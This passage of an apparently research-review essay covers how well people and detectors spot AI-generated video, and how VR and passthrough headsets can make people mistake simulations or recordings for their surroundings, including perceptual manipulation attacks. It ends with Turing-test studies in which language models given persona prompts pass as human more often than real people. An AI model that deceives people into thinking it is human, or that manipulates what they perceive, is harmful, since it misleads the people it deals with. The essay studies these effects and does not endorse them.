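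Commercial models are not always more convincing than open-source ones. Reviewers of crisis footage in *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* caught 68.6% of the clips from open-source models and 52.9% of those from closed ones, but viewers in DF26 caught about 41% of the open-source clips and 65% of the commercial ones. A model that generates a convincing flood may be less convincing when it generates a person giving an interview.

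Researchers also choose their clips differently. For *Synthetic Realities*, designers made several candidates for each fake clip and kept the best, so the results tell us more about what a careful forger could do than about typical output. Cooke and colleagues aimed for the average quality of synthetic media online and used older generators, yet their participants had one of the lowest scores. Browsing speed might explain the low score, but better fakes cannot. Someone going through a feed at their usual pace has less chance to notice a bad shadow than someone replaying a clip up to ten times, as the viewers in DF26 could.

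An easier question can also raise scores. Klein and colleagues showed 36 people a real and a synthetic clip in succession and asked which was which. The participants reliably picked out the synthetic clip, doing best when they had the picture and worst when they had only the sound. This is consistent with the lower scores from other studies, because viewers with a d′ of 0.77 and no bias would get 65% right judging clips singly and 71% judging them in pairs.

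People scored highest in a test by Wang and colleagues, in which ten annotators, some of them researchers in video generation, were right 87.5% of the time. They watched with sound where it was available. The test used ASMR videos, close-up recordings of tapping, slicing and whispering that many people find relaxing. These show the kind of contact between objects that generators handle badly, and some run for more than 20 seconds.

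That score probably depends on few clips. Wang and colleagues report accuracy and F1, which combines the share of fakes caught with the share of clips labelled fake that really were fake. Both figures exactly match a test in which people caught 37 of 40 fakes, ten from each of four generators, and wrongly flagged 7 of 40 real clips. If those are the actual counts, the annotators' 81% accuracy against the most convincing generator, Veo 3.1 Fast, depends on catching eight fakes out of ten. The result is still far above chance, and it shows that people can do well when clips contain plenty of evidence. It is much weaker evidence of how well they would judge a silent five-second clip of a politician.

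### People against detectors

Software could recognise the StyleGAN2 faces that the students could not. One detector in the study by Pehlivanoglu and colleagues classified 97% of both the real and the generated faces correctly. It was designed to find the traces that GANs leave in an image, which people evidently don't see. A second detector, which looked for unusual patterns in the images' frequencies, reached 79%.

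On video, by contrast, people did better than the two detectors tested, averaging 63% accuracy against 49% and 39%. The better detector flagged 83% of the fakes but also 86% of the real clips, so it could not usefully tell them apart. Pehlivanoglu and colleagues had deliberately excluded detectors trained on the dataset that supplied the clips. The test is therefore a fair measure of how those two detectors handle unfamiliar material, but not of what machines can do with video in general.

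DF26 shows how much a detector's training matters. Shykula and colleagues tested nine detectors, all trained on an older collection of manipulated faces, and measured how often each rated a random fake as more suspicious than a random real clip. Guessing would score 50%, and the detectors scored from 44% to 70%. The students' d′ of 0.77 corresponds to about 71% on this measure, so they roughly matched the best detector.

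Shykula and colleagues then retrained that detector on clips from a single recent open-source generator. Its score rose from 66.5% to 96.8% against Grok Imagine and from 76.6% to 95.6% against Veo 3.1, although the training clips included none from either. Its score against Kling 3.0 hardly changed. When they retrained the detector on clips from LTX 2.3 instead, it became slightly worse on average. Training on recent clips can evidently improve detection a great deal, but it is hard to predict for which generators.

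People and detectors also miss different fakes. Viewers could not distinguish the LTX 2.3 clips from real footage, but those clips were among the easier ones for several detectors, which scored 80% to 84% on them. Most of the detectors did worse than guessing on Grok Imagine clips, which people found easiest to catch. People and detectors together might therefore do better than either alone. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May* (2026) describes an experiment by Groh and colleagues in which groups of people improved when they could see a machine's prediction.

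People and detection software miss some of the same fakes. In a study of crisis footage, 633 generated clips fooled all five reviewers. When the researchers gave Google's Gemini these clips along with real ones, its accuracy averaged about 55% across the two kinds, and seven conventional detectors did no better than guessing. When the researchers simulated what happens to a video as it circulates on social media, the share of fakes caught by models specially trained to find them fell from 46.0% to 1.4%.

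General-purpose AI models were less accurate than people on the ASMR clips. Gemini 3 Pro, the best model that Wang and colleagues tested, was 71% accurate, compared with 87.5% for the human annotators. The gap was narrower on clips from Veo 3.1 Fast, at 78% against 81%. The models received only eight frames from each video, while people watched all of it. Some models relied on the visible watermark that Sora 2 puts on its videos. When the researchers removed it, one model's accuracy dropped from 95.4% to 53.4%.

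Asking more people doesn't reliably make up for poor detection. *Beyond Seeing Is Believing* collected ten judgements from online workers on each of 96 videos. The workers seldom called an authentic video fake, but they missed many manipulated ones. Pooling their answers made the verdicts more consistent, though a majority vote is still wrong when most workers miss the manipulation.

### Confidence and sharing

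People can allow for their poor judgement if they know how poor it is. Xue and colleagues distinguish three kinds of overconfidence: expecting too high a score, ranking oneself too high against others, and being too certain about particular answers. Before the test, participants predicted that they would get 61.9% right, and they got 62.5%. Their average certainty about individual answers was also close, at 63.7%. But on average they ranked themselves at the 63rd percentile of American adults, when the average rank within any group is the 50th.

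Individual participants made large errors in predicting their scores, which the averages don't show. The lowest-scoring quarter predicted they would get 59% right and got 45%, while the highest-scoring quarter predicted 64% and got 82%. Xue and colleagues liken this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which the least competent people overrate themselves most.

Luck probably accounts for much of the pattern. If everyone had equal ability, scores on an 18-clip test would still vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 11.4 percentage points. The observed standard deviation was 13.7, so roughly 70% of the variance between participants may be luck. If so, the bottom quarter would average about 57% on new clips, close to what they had predicted for themselves.

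Participants also rated how likely they would be to send each clip to family or friends on a seven-point scale, and the average answer was 2.44. People who were more certain than their accuracy justified were more willing to share. An increase of one standard deviation in this excess certainty was associated with a rating 0.33 points higher. The other two forms of overconfidence had no clear link with sharing once the researchers accounted for all three.

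The link between certainty and sharing reversed when participants thought a clip was AI-generated, with excess certainty going with less willingness to share. Some people may choose high numbers on any scale, which could explain a positive link but not this reversal. People seem to act more readily on a judgement they feel sure of, whether they think a clip is real or AI-generated. The study can't show that certainty causes sharing, though. Participants also had to judge each clip's origin before deciding whether to share it, which social media platforms don't normally ask people to do.

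### Doubt about authentic footage

Fakes can also do damage by making people distrust real recordings. Wolf, Samaradivakara and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Believing*, divided 100 people into two groups. One watched realistic, clearly labelled AI-generated videos, and the other watched videos made by people. Both groups then watched videos made by people. Those who had seen the AI videos reported more doubt that the later videos were authentic and less confidence in their own judgement.

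The effect appeared even in the first group, which nobody had deceived, so the labels did not prevent it. A likely explanation is that people demanded more evidence before accepting a video as real, which is a shift in response bias. The second phase contained no fakes, so the experiment could not distinguish greater suspicion from a poorer ability to tell real from fake.

The viewers in DF26 tended to judge clips as real. Without that bias, they would have judged about 65% of the fakes and about 65% of the real clips correctly. They would have caught 12 more of every 100 fakes, but also rejected 11 more of every 100 real clips. That extra suspicion might help someone checking footage from an anonymous source, but it would do more harm than good in a feed where real clips far outnumber fakes.

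Some of this doubt arises without any fakes. In *Is Seeing Believing?* (2026), researchers asked people whether a video had been digitally altered, and some who had watched the unaltered version said yes. The question itself may have made them suspicious.

### Does training help?

Training can make people better at finding fakes, but it often makes them more suspicious of real images too. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination of Real and AI-Generated Images* (Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues, 2026) reviews an experiment by Chen and colleagues in which training raised accuracy on GAN-generated faces by nearly 20 percentage points and lowered it on real faces by 5. The gain was much larger than the loss, so people became better at telling the two apart. The paper also discusses a study in which a written checklist of things to look for, with no examples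 or feedback, made no significant difference.

Kamali and colleagues themselves trained 32 intelligence analysts who work for the US government. Each analyst judged 40 images, attended a 30-minute presentation, and judged 40 more. The presentation used 50 generated images and 7 real ones to explain five kinds of error:

- impossible anatomy, such as malformed hands;
- an artificial style, such as plastic-looking skin;
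- objects that could not work, or garbled lettering;
- violations of physics, such as inconsistent shadows;
- scenes that make no historical or cultural sense.

Accuracy rose from 72% by 9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 15.4). Most of the improvement was on real images, where accuracy rose by 14.2 points, although that estimate is very uncertain (0.7 to 27.7). The analysts therefore did not improve by becoming more suspicious. The presentation had warned them against relying too heavily on one clue, which may have stopped them from judging a photograph fake because of an odd-looking hand.

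Half of the analysts saw one set of images before the training and the other half saw it afterwards, so differences in difficulty between the sets can't explain the gain. Practice might explain it, because everyone had already judged 40 images before starting their second set. People who repeated the Midjourney test without expert teaching improved only a little, which suggests that practice alone does not help much, but they were judging a harder set.

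The training may also go out of date, because learning to spot malformed hands and garbled lettering helps only while generators still produce them. Kamali and colleagues worked with the analysts in 2024, using still images from Midjourney, Adobe Firefly and Stable Diffusion.

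## Can a headset make people mistake a simulation for the room around them?

Someone watching a generated video on a phone can still see the room around them. A headset replaces the whole view, so it could in principle deceive people about the room itself. Experimenters did this as early as 2012, with a display of only 640 by 480 pixels. Their participants believed they were seeing their surroundings through the headset's camera. Nobody has yet built a headset whose picture would pass for the view without it.

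Display engineers are trying to build a screen with no visible flaws, though most of them don't want to deceive anyone. The experimenters left the flaws in and relied on people either not noticing them or blaming them on the equipment. So far, the experimenters' approach has been much more successful at deceiving people.

### What a display would have to match

Meta's researchers aim to build a headset that passes what they call the *visual Turing test*, which it would do if people could not tell its virtual scenes from the physical world. In *Windows on the Future*, a post for the company, Jaloza (2025) wrote that no present-day VR system had passed. Jaloza calls the test a subjective rubric, and it has no fixed procedure or pass mark, unlike the graphics Turing test.

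Resolution is the easiest requirement to quantify. Engineers count how many pixels fit within one degree of the wearer's view, about half the width of a thumb at arm's length. They have often treated 60 pixels per degree as enough, because someone with 20/20 vision can make out details a sixtieth of a degree across. But about 30% of people see better than that, according to the VR news site UploadVR.

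Ashraf, Chapiro and Mantiuk (2024), in *Resolution Limit of the Eye*, measured the limit directly with a screen that slid towards or away from the observer. Moving the screen changes the number of pixels per degree smoothly, whereas resizing the picture in software would have altered its fine detail. Their 18 observers could detect black-and-white detail at up to 94 pixels per degree on average, and individuals reached 120. For a typical observer, the limit falls to about 41 pixels per degree at 10 degrees from the centre of gaze, and to 22 at 20 degrees.

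Meta has built two prototype headsets that each meet part of the requirement. Tiramisu nearly matches the eye's average resolution but has a narrow field of view. Boba 3 covers almost everything the wearer could see, but its resolution is not much better than that of Meta's consumer headset, the Quest 3.

| | Pixels per degree | Width of view | Share of the human field of view |
|---|---|---|---|
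| Human vision | 94 on average | about 200° | 100% |
| Tiramisu | 90 | 33° | about 5% |
| Boba 3 | 30 | 180° | 96% |
| Quest 3 | 25 | 110° | 46% |

Jaloza gives the figures in the last column for Boba 3 and the Quest 3, and the figure for Tiramisu follows from its dimensions. Apple's Vision Pro has 34 pixels per degree, according to Android Central's *Meta's Tiramisu and Boba prototype headsets deliver hyperrealistic VR* (2025).

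The difficulty is the number of pixels. Tiramisu needs about 3,000 pixels across its 33-degree view. A 200-degree view with 94 pixels per degree would need 18,800. Boba 3 has about 4,000 across for each eye and already requires a top-of-the-range computer.

People see sharply only at the centre of their gaze, so a headset that tracks the wearer's eyes can draw the rest of the scene in less detail. This technique, called foveated rendering, is reaching consumers. *Meta VR Glasses Officially Announced, Shipping Spring 2027 For $1300* (Heaney, 2026) lists it among the features of a 100-gram device that gets its computing power from a separate puck. Foveated rendering reduces the computing required, but the screen still needs fine pixels wherever the wearer might look.

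Brightness also matters. Tiramisu reaches 1,400 nits, a unit of brightness, and the Quest 3 reaches about 100. White paper in a well-lit room gives off about 150 nits, so Tiramisu could match most of what is in the room. In direct sunlight, the same paper gives off closer to 30,000 nits, so no headset in the table could reproduce a sunny windowsill.

More pixels would not solve the problem of focus. When someone looks at a nearby cup, their eyes turn inwards and the lenses inside them adjust to the same distance. An ordinary headset shows its image at one fixed optical distance, so when a virtual cup appears half a metre away, the wearer's eyes turn inwards to look at it but have to focus further away. Meta's *Demo or Die* (2023) presents a prototype called Butterscotch Varifocal, which changes its focal distance to suit what the wearer is looking at.

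Laboratory displays without a headset's limits on size and weight, such as Zhong and colleagues' multi-focal display, have come closer. In *Quantifying reality of ultra-realistic 3-D displays*, March, Hammou and colleagues (2026) study how resolution and contrast affect realism in such tests. They think virtual images "almost indistinguishable from real scenes" are becoming possible.

### The room through a camera

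Many headsets have a *passthrough* mode, which films the wearer's surroundings and shows them on the internal screens. Software can then add virtual objects to the picture, which is usually called *mixed reality*. People using passthrough are watching live video of the room, though they may feel that they are looking at the room itself.

Wang, Ping and colleagues (2026), in *The Perceptual Cost of Passthrough*, measured how much of normal vision this video preserves. They gave 24 people with normal or corrected eyesight three tests, both with the naked eye and through the Vision Pro, the Quest 3 and the older Quest Pro. Participants said which way a shrinking letter E pointed, read letters that grew fainter, and sorted coloured caps by hue. Half did the tests in normal indoor light and half in dimmer light.

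None of the three headsets gave normal sharpness of vision in either light. Sharpness was worse on all of them in the dimmer light, although the dimming did not significantly affect people's sight without a headset. Only the Vision Pro gave any participants normal contrast sensitivity. The Quest Pro in both lights and the Quest 3 in dim light reduced it to a level that would count as a visual disability. Colour vision was less impaired, except on the Quest Pro.

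The published resolution of the headsets was a poor guide to what people could see through them. The centre of the passthrough picture has an estimated 18 pixels per degree on the Quest 3 and about 55 on the Vision Pro, yet in normal light the two did not differ significantly in sharpness. A pixel count does not show how much detail the cameras, lenses and image processing may lose before the picture reaches the screen.

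People could easily tell these pictures from their own view of the room, but a wearer in passthrough mode can't see the room directly to compare. A recording or a virtual chair therefore only has to look like the headset's picture of a room or a chair, which is a far lower standard than that of the visual Turing test. Borg and colleagues needed a peephole to hide the differences between their real and virtual pyramids. Passthrough would hide some of those differences by making the real pyramid look worse.

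### Changes that people miss

Swapping the camera picture for a simulation may still cause a visible jump, but change blindness, a well-known weakness of attention, can hide it. *Comparative Analysis of Change Blindness in Virtual Reality and Augmented Reality Environments* (Kim, Han and Cho, 2023) describes change blindness as failing to notice an alteration that happens during a brief interruption or distraction. Without the flicker of movement that normally accompanies a change, people have to compare the new view with their memory of the old one, and they seem to remember much less of a scene than they think.

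A headset can hide a change to an object by making it while the wearer is looking elsewhere. In *Change Blindness in 3D Virtual Reality*, Vasser, Kängsepp and Aru (2015) tracked people's heads and altered objects only while those objects were out of view. Participants were searching for the changes but still missed up to 25% of them. Among the 50 people tested in the laboratory, a search lasted 27 seconds on average.

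In *inattentional blindness*, people miss something in uninterrupted view because they are attending to something else. In *Inattentional Blindness in Virtual Reality Multisensory Tasks*, Keyvanara and Allison (2026) shifted the virtual scene slightly while people were moving an object, and found that they were generally less sensitive to small shifts than when they had no such task. People who did the task with their gaze alone detected larger shifts more easily than those who also used a hand.

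Missing a change leaves a person with a false belief only if the change makes something they already believed untrue, such as that the man in the laboratory coat is standing by the door.

### A recording in place of the room

Suzuki, Wakisaka and Fujii used this kind of change in *Substitutional Reality System* (2012). They told 21 people that they would be evaluating a new immersive interface. Each participant first came into a room to receive instructions, and paid no attention to a panoramic camera filming the conversation. After the participant left, the researchers replaced the camera with a chair, adjusted so that the participant's eyes would be where the lens had been.

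The participant then returned, sat down and put on a headset with a camera on the front and noise-cancelling headphones. At first the participant saw and heard the room live, as the experimenter stood there and asked whether the headset was comfortable. When the participant turned to look around, the experimenter switched the display to a panoramic recording made earlier, in which he walked up and asked similar questions, pausing a few seconds after each for a reply. The headset tracked the participant's head and displayed the matching part of the panorama, so the participant could look around the recorded room normally.

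All 21 participants answered the recorded questions aloud as if the experimenter were there, and afterwards said they hadn't noticed the switch. They may have said this out of politeness, but their answers to the recorded questions support it.

Participants next watched the recording from the instruction session, which showed them coming through the door and chatting with the experimenter for two or three minutes. All of them realised they were not seeing live events, which suggests they hadn't merely been playing along with whatever appeared.

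Ten of them then watched a third recording, in which the experimenter said the scene was live and asked whether they could tell. Seven were fooled again, and some confidently told him that they could. The other three recognised the recording by its sound quality. When the display returned to the live room, the people who had been fooled were often unsure whether it was live.

Suzuki and colleagues contrast this with experiments on *choice blindness*, in which people pick a card, receive a different one by sleight of hand, and explain why they chose the one they received. Once they know about the trick, they stop making up explanations. Knowing about the headset's trick protected participants much less, perhaps because it did not help them tell which scene they were in. But the recorded experimenter had told them that the scene was live, and nobody heard the same announcement in a scene that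 really was live. Some of the seven may have believed the scene was live because he said so, so the result does not measure how well they could distinguish live scenes from recorded ones by looking.

One participant disobeyed an instruction to keep his hands on his thighs and raised a hand in front of his face. He couldn't see it, because it wasn't in the recording. He was confused but kept answering questions. He doubted where his hand was rather than whether the room was real, later explaining that he thought he must have put the hand outside his field of view.

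Head movements offered a visible clue throughout to which scenes were recorded. When people move their heads, near objects shift against the background more than distant ones do, an effect called *motion parallax*. The live camera captured this effect because it moved with the head, but the panoramic recording lacked it because it was made from one fixed point. In the first experiment, nobody discovered the difference unprompted, even after learning that some scenes were recordings.

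Suzuki and colleagues then explained the clue to ten people, who watched a red chair for it in a series of ten-second scenes and judged whether each scene was live or recorded. They got a high proportion right, whether the chair was one metre away or four, and did better when they moved their shoulders as well as their heads. The same equipment had fooled every naive participant, so a system can fail a discrimination test and still deceive people who don't know what to look for.

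A last experiment measured how much turning the head helps hide the switch. The two pictures never lined up perfectly, so the view shifted slightly when one replaced the other. Ten people turned their heads at different speeds and pressed a button whenever they noticed a switch.

| Speed of head movement when the switch occurred | Switches detected |
|---|---|
| Nearly still (under 32° per second) | 76% |
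| Slow (32–64°) | 45% |
| Fast (64–96°) | 36% |
| Very fast (over 96°) | 21% |

Even during slow movement, people who were waiting for the switches missed more than half of them. The fastest speed is roughly that of someone turning round quickly. In the main experiment, the participants were not expecting a switch, and the experimenter could choose when to make it.

But the system had severe limits. Participants had to stay in the chair, and they had to avoid looking down because their bodies weren't in the recording. The recorded experimenter could not respond to anything they said, so the illusion depended on his asking questions with predictable answers.

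### A reconstruction in place of the camera view

A computer model of the room avoids some of these limits because software can draw it from wherever the wearer's head is, so near and distant objects shift against each other as they should when the head moves. In *SwitchAR*, Wombacher, Li and Gugenheimer (2025) reconstructed a real room in three dimensions and replaced the headset's camera picture with the reconstruction while people were wearing the headset. The software then altered what they saw before switching back to the cameras.

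The purpose was to bring *redirected walking*, a virtual reality technique, into passthrough. In this technique, the virtual scene turns slightly more or less than the wearer does. The wearer corrects for this without noticing, and so walks a different path through the physical room than they think. A headset can't easily alter a live camera picture this way, but it can alter a reconstruction that the wearer mistakes for the live picture.

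None of the 20 participants noticed the switch from camera to reconstruction, and only one noticed the manipulation that followed. The researchers then told them that a manipulation had taken place and repeated the procedure. Nobody noticed the switch this time either, although 20 people are too few to show that nobody would.

SwitchAR's result is more impressive than Suzuki and colleagues' in one respect, because the substitute was a computer-generated room rather than a film of the real one. But the second run is easy to overstate, because participants knew that something was manipulated but not that the walls would at some point stop being video. The ten people who watched the red chair had been given a precise description of the clue, and they did well. Participants in SwitchAR might also have done better if someone had told them which flaws a reconstruction tends to have.

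### Virtual objects among real ones

Replacing a whole room takes preparation, but mixed reality applications routinely add objects to a room or change how existing ones look. Security researchers call the malicious use of this ability *perceptual manipulation attacks*. Cheng and collaborators tested three kinds of attack in person on 21 people. They found that the manipulations slowed participants' reactions and that participants tended to attribute anything strange to a malfunction.

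In *Is It Real?*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) asked 12 experts to imagine how someone might exploit confusion between virtual and physical things, and sorted the resulting 36 scenarios into two classes. An *injection* adds a virtual object to the scene, either a copy of something already there, such as a second apple beside a real one, or something new, such as a sign saying that a shop is closed. An *overlay* changes the appearance of a physical object. It may make the object look like a different kind of thing, or leave it recognisable but give it a false property, such as a stain or a brand name.

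The researchers then tried one example of each on 26 people wearing a Vision Pro, who thought they were evaluating helpful applications. While assembling building blocks, participants found virtual copies of the blocks that triggered an advertisement when touched. While tidying a desk, they needed a bin that the headset had disguised as a flower pot. In a pretend shop, they chose between pairs of identical goods. The headset put an attractive virtual design on the more expensive item and an unpleasant one on the cheaper item. As they walked between tasks, they encountered a virtual wet-floor sign, a folding table and a stack of boxes.

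Wang, Yao and colleagues report success rates of 85% to 100%, but these measure how often people's behaviour changed. The study's details show that people were mistaken about what was real at quite different rates.

| | What participants did | What they believed |
|---|---|---|
| Copied blocks | 26 of 26 touched at least one | 22 mistook at least one for a real block |
| Disguised bin | 22 of 26 gave up on the task that needed it | 11 knew that the flowers were virtual |
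| Virtual designs on goods | 22 or 23 of 26 let them influence the choice | many knew that the designs were virtual |
| Virtual obstacles | 23 of 26 walked round at least one | 3 mistook them for physical objects |

The blocks are the clearest evidence of deception. They were familiar objects among others just like them. Of the 22 people who mistook one for real, 15 did so more than once. Four other people touched the copies out of curiosity or to check what they were.

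By contrast, only three of the 26 participants took the virtual obstacles for real. The paper's introduction gives 88% as the share who detoured around obstacles they recognised as virtual, but that figure includes those three. Without them, it is 20 of 26, or 77%. Some of the 20 detoured out of habit. One explained that the virtual object might be hiding something real, which is a sensible concern for someone who can't see the floor behind it. Stepping aside takes little effort, so people will do it even if they are nearly certain that the boxes aren't there.

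People behaved in much the same way in earlier passthrough experiments by a researcher named Steptoe. According to Road to VR, they shook their heads to see whether an object stayed in place, and they kept avoiding simulated boxes even after working out that the boxes were fake. As with the virtual pit, an experimenter who counted these detours as deceptions would be measuring something closer to presence.

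A riskier action is better evidence that someone has mistaken the simulation for the room. Wang, Yao and colleagues cite an experiment by Wiesing, Comadran and Slater in which 20% of people in virtual reality sat down on a virtual chair without checking whether anything was underneath. Caution can't explain this, since a cautious person would have felt for the seat. Some may have trusted the experimenters to provide a real chair in the same spot, but that would also be a false belief about the room.

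The shopping results provide the least evidence about deception. The two T-shirts in a pair were identical apart from the virtual logo, and nobody was spending real money. Someone could know that the headset had drawn the Nike logo and still prefer that shirt without being mistaken about anything.

There was also no control group. Wang, Yao and colleagues argue that the baselines are obvious, because nobody would detour on a clear path or overlook a bin in plain sight. That argument is reasonable for the bin but less satisfactory for the obstacles, where the interesting comparison would be with real boxes. According to a study they cite, by Coolen and colleagues, people negotiate holographic obstacles differently from physical ones.

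The paper claims that the most effective attacks were also the hardest to detect, because participants rated the shop and the obstacles as more plausible and less tiring than the other two tasks. I doubt that the data support this. Success rates of 85% and 88% among 26 people differ by one person. Most participants also knew the obstacles were virtual, so they did detect them in the ordinary sense. The ratings show only that a stack of boxes in a corridor seems more natural than a building block that plays an advertisement.

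A safer finding is that nobody initially suspected an attack. When asked about the advertisements, seven people suspected a bug and seven thought the advertisements were part of the experiment. As Wang, Yao and colleagues acknowledge, the cover story probably encouraged this, since people who agree to evaluate an application expect to find faults in it.

### Why a poor picture can be enough

In all these experiments the wearers knew they had a headset on. To be deceived, they only had to believe that it was showing them the view from its cameras, not that they were seeing the room with their own eyes. Someone who believes this can attribute blur, odd colours, a slight jump or a delay to the headset, though the same flaws would expose a simulation to someone who expected a perfect picture.

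Participants in *Is It Real?* said they tried to judge objects by their shadows, edges and colours, but passthrough made the real objects look slightly unreal too. Touch was the most reliable test.

A study of ordinary virtual reality gives the best evidence of how people explain away what they notice. Yang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Inception Attacks*, had 27 people try out several applications on a Quest Pro, returning now and then to the headset's home screen to fill in a form. Partway through, the researchers replaced the home screen and the web browser with imitations. The participants already knew that they were in a virtual environment, so they were not mistaken about the room. They were mistaken about whose software they were using, and all of them typed their institutional ID into the false browser. (The researchers discarded the IDs.)

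Only one person voiced any suspicion before the researchers explained what had happened. That person used VR daily and would have looked into it outside an experiment. After the explanation, 14 of the 27 participants remembered differences, such as a cursor of the wrong size or a missing list of recent applications. All but the suspicious one had put these down to normal glitches or variations in performance.

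Experienced users seem to have noticed more. Seven of the nine who used VR daily or weekly recalled a difference, compared with five of the ten occasional users and two of the eight beginners. The groups are small, and people may remember things differently after learning there was something to see. Although the regular users noticed more, they were only a little more suspicious. Several said they were used to glitches, and one added that frequent updates make it hard to know how the system should look. Experience had taught them what a headset normally shows, but also that departures from it are usually harmless.

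This also helps to explain why the 2012 recordings worked. Each session began with a live view through the same crude display, so participants were used to how the room looked in it before the switch to a recording. Suzuki and colleagues argue that this convinced participants that the scene was live, and that the conviction then persisted without further support. A sharper display would have made the live view more convincing, but it might also have made recorded scenes easier to tell from live ones.

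Better displays could therefore make this kind of deception harder for a time. If passthrough video came close to normal vision, wearers would be less likely to blame the headset for an object's blurred edge, and a simulation would have to improve by as much to go unnoticed. Nobody seems to have tested this by comparing the same substitution on a poor headset and a good one.

A second experiment by Yang and colleagues shows the limits of expectation. Twelve people spoke to an interviewer in the social application VRChat, where both appeared as cartoon-like avatars. They heard the interviewer live for the first two questions and recordings for the next two. Ten suspected nothing. The two who became suspicious both knew the interviewer from daily life. One had asked for a question to be clarified and received no answer, and the other found a recorded response too indifferent. People will blame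 the equipment for poor sound or a strange cursor, but less readily when a friend ignores them.

### Real things taken for virtual ones

People can also make the opposite mistake and dismiss something physical as virtual. When the bin was disguised as a flower pot, eleven participants could tell that the flowers were not real and concluded that the whole pot was an illusion. It did not occur to them that there might be a bin underneath.

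People can also mistake a simulation for reality when they remember it later. *Using Visual Cues to Prevent Memory Confusion* (Petiot, Sauzéon and Dragicevic, 2025) gives the example of a man who walks past a virtual advertisement for a coffee shop that has not been built yet. He knows at the time that the advertisement is virtual, but later remembers the shop as real and mentions it to a friend. He remembers what he saw but is wrong about where it came from, which psychologists call *source confusion*. A headset can therefore leave someone with a false belief about the world even if it never deceived them while they wore it.

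Petiot and colleagues found five experiments on the subject. In each, people looked at a mixture of virtual and physical objects. Between a few minutes and two weeks later, they had to say which objects they had seen and whether each had been virtual or physical. In the four experiments that used virtual reality, people confused virtual and physical objects between 17% and 27% of the time.

The fifth used a mixed reality display and had a much higher rate. Participants saw simple geometric shapes, some of them virtual and others 3D-printed, all through the same webcam. They were wrong more than 40% of the time, when guessing would make them wrong 50% of the time. As with passthrough, the camera had made the physical objects look more like virtual ones. Letting people handle the shapes brought the rate down to 27%, which fits with the reliance on touch in *Is It Real?*

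In three of the five experiments, people were more likely to remember a real object as virtual than a virtual object as real. Researchers call this the "it-had-to-be-virtual" effect. The proposed explanation is a form of response bias in which people expect memories of virtual things to be fainter, so they take a faint memory as a sign that the object was virtual.

The bias offers some protection against believing that a virtual coffee shop is real, but it could be dangerous if it led someone to take a real step or a real car for a virtual one. These studies tested only memory for harmless objects, and a person who is unsure whether a teapot they saw two weeks ago was virtual may have no such doubt about a car in front of them.

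Chalmers recommends the obvious remedy of marking virtual objects. Petiot and colleagues have collected ideas for these marks from 151 works of fiction, where holograms tend to glow, flicker or be see-through. They plan to test whether such effects help people remember what was virtual. They will use videos instead of a headset, because virtual objects in current headsets already differ from real ones in ways the researchers can't control.

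A glow would have helped the people who reached for virtual blocks, but not the eleven who already knew the flowers were virtual and needed to know what the flowers were hiding. Wang, Yao and colleagues suggest a control that lets the wearer turn off everything applications have added, leaving only the camera feed. The headset's own system would have to provide it, because an application that had disguised the bin could also fake the undisguised view of the desk.

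## Can a program pass for a person?

People can question a conversation partner but not a video. When recordings replaced the interviewer in the VRChat experiment, one participant grew suspicious because a request for clarification went unanswered. Language models can answer such requests, and in text chats of five to fifteen minutes, ordinary judges now take models with suitable instructions to be human at least as often as they do the real people competing against them. There is much less evidence on whether software can pass for a particular person among that person's friends.

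### What Turing's game tests

Turing's imitation game begins with a man and a woman, both out of sight, who answer an interrogator's typed questions. The man tries to pass for the woman, while the woman tries to help the interrogator tell them apart. Turing then asks whether the interrogator will be wrong as often when a machine takes the man's part. By this standard, a machine succeeds if it passes for a human as often as a man passes for a woman.

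Most later tests leave out the man and the woman and measure whether interrogators are right more than 50% of the time. Others have required a program to fool interrogators 30% of the time, because Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of being right after five minutes. *A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues, 2025) points out that this was a forecast, not a pass mark. The organisers of a 2014 event used the 30% threshold when they announced that Eugene Goostman, a chatbot posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, had passed. Its supposed age and nationality gave judges a reason to excuse its mistakes.

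Turing proposed the game as a substitute for asking whether machines can think, but it directly measures whether a machine can mislead someone. *Stuck in the Turing Matrix* (Collins, 2026) cites Natale's argument that deceit, from fraud to the banal deception of a voice assistant, has been inseparable from the growth of AI. If Natale is right, a test that rewards fooling the judge is typical of the field.

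*In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (Gonçalves, 2025) disputes the charge that Turing encouraged trickery, and traces that charge to the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum. In 1966 Weizenbaum described ELIZA, a simple scripted chatbot that led people to attribute intelligence to it, as a "striking form of Turing's test". Turing wanted a machine that had learned to converse and made humanlike mistakes as a by-product. In a 1951 lecture, he said that arranging a machine's education so that it grew into a form chosen in advance would be "a gross form of cheating". Gonçalves concludes that a machine qualifies for Turing's test only if nobody has engineered it specifically to pass.

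This is a persuasive account of what Turing wanted. But it fits poorly with Gonçalves's own statement that language models now enable machines to pass, because the models with the best results were given instructions written to help them pass.

That objection no longer applies if the game tests only deception, since a fraudster can use any trick that works. The gullibility of judges, which would be a flaw in a test of intelligence, is then part of what the experimenter wants to measure. A score of 50% also has no special significance. A program that judges pick as the human over a real person 70% of the time is more deceptive than one they pick 50% of the time, even though the second is harder to tell from a person.

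### Five minutes with a stranger

For *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) recruited 126 undergraduates and 158 people from a website that pays participants. In each game, an interrogator used a split screen to exchange messages with a person and a program, then said which was the person. Games lasted up to five minutes, with a median of eight messages per conversation.

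Some models received a plain prompt telling them they were in a Turing test and had to convince the interrogator that they were human. It also supplied recent news and other things a participant would know. Others also received the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The table shows how often interrogators picked the program as the human.

| Program | Undergraduates | Online participants | Both groups |
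|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, plain prompt | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, plain prompt | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, plain prompt | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Interrogators picked the real person over GPT-4.5 with its persona in only 27% of games, compared with 77% for ELIZA.

A score of 50% doesn't show that the program deceived anybody, because interrogators who have no idea will guess. Suppose that they have some reason to prefer the program in a share D of the games, have some reason to prefer the human in a share C, and guess in the rest. The program then wins D games outright and half of those decided by guessing:

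win rate = D + (1 − D − C)/2, so D − C = 2 × win rate − 1.

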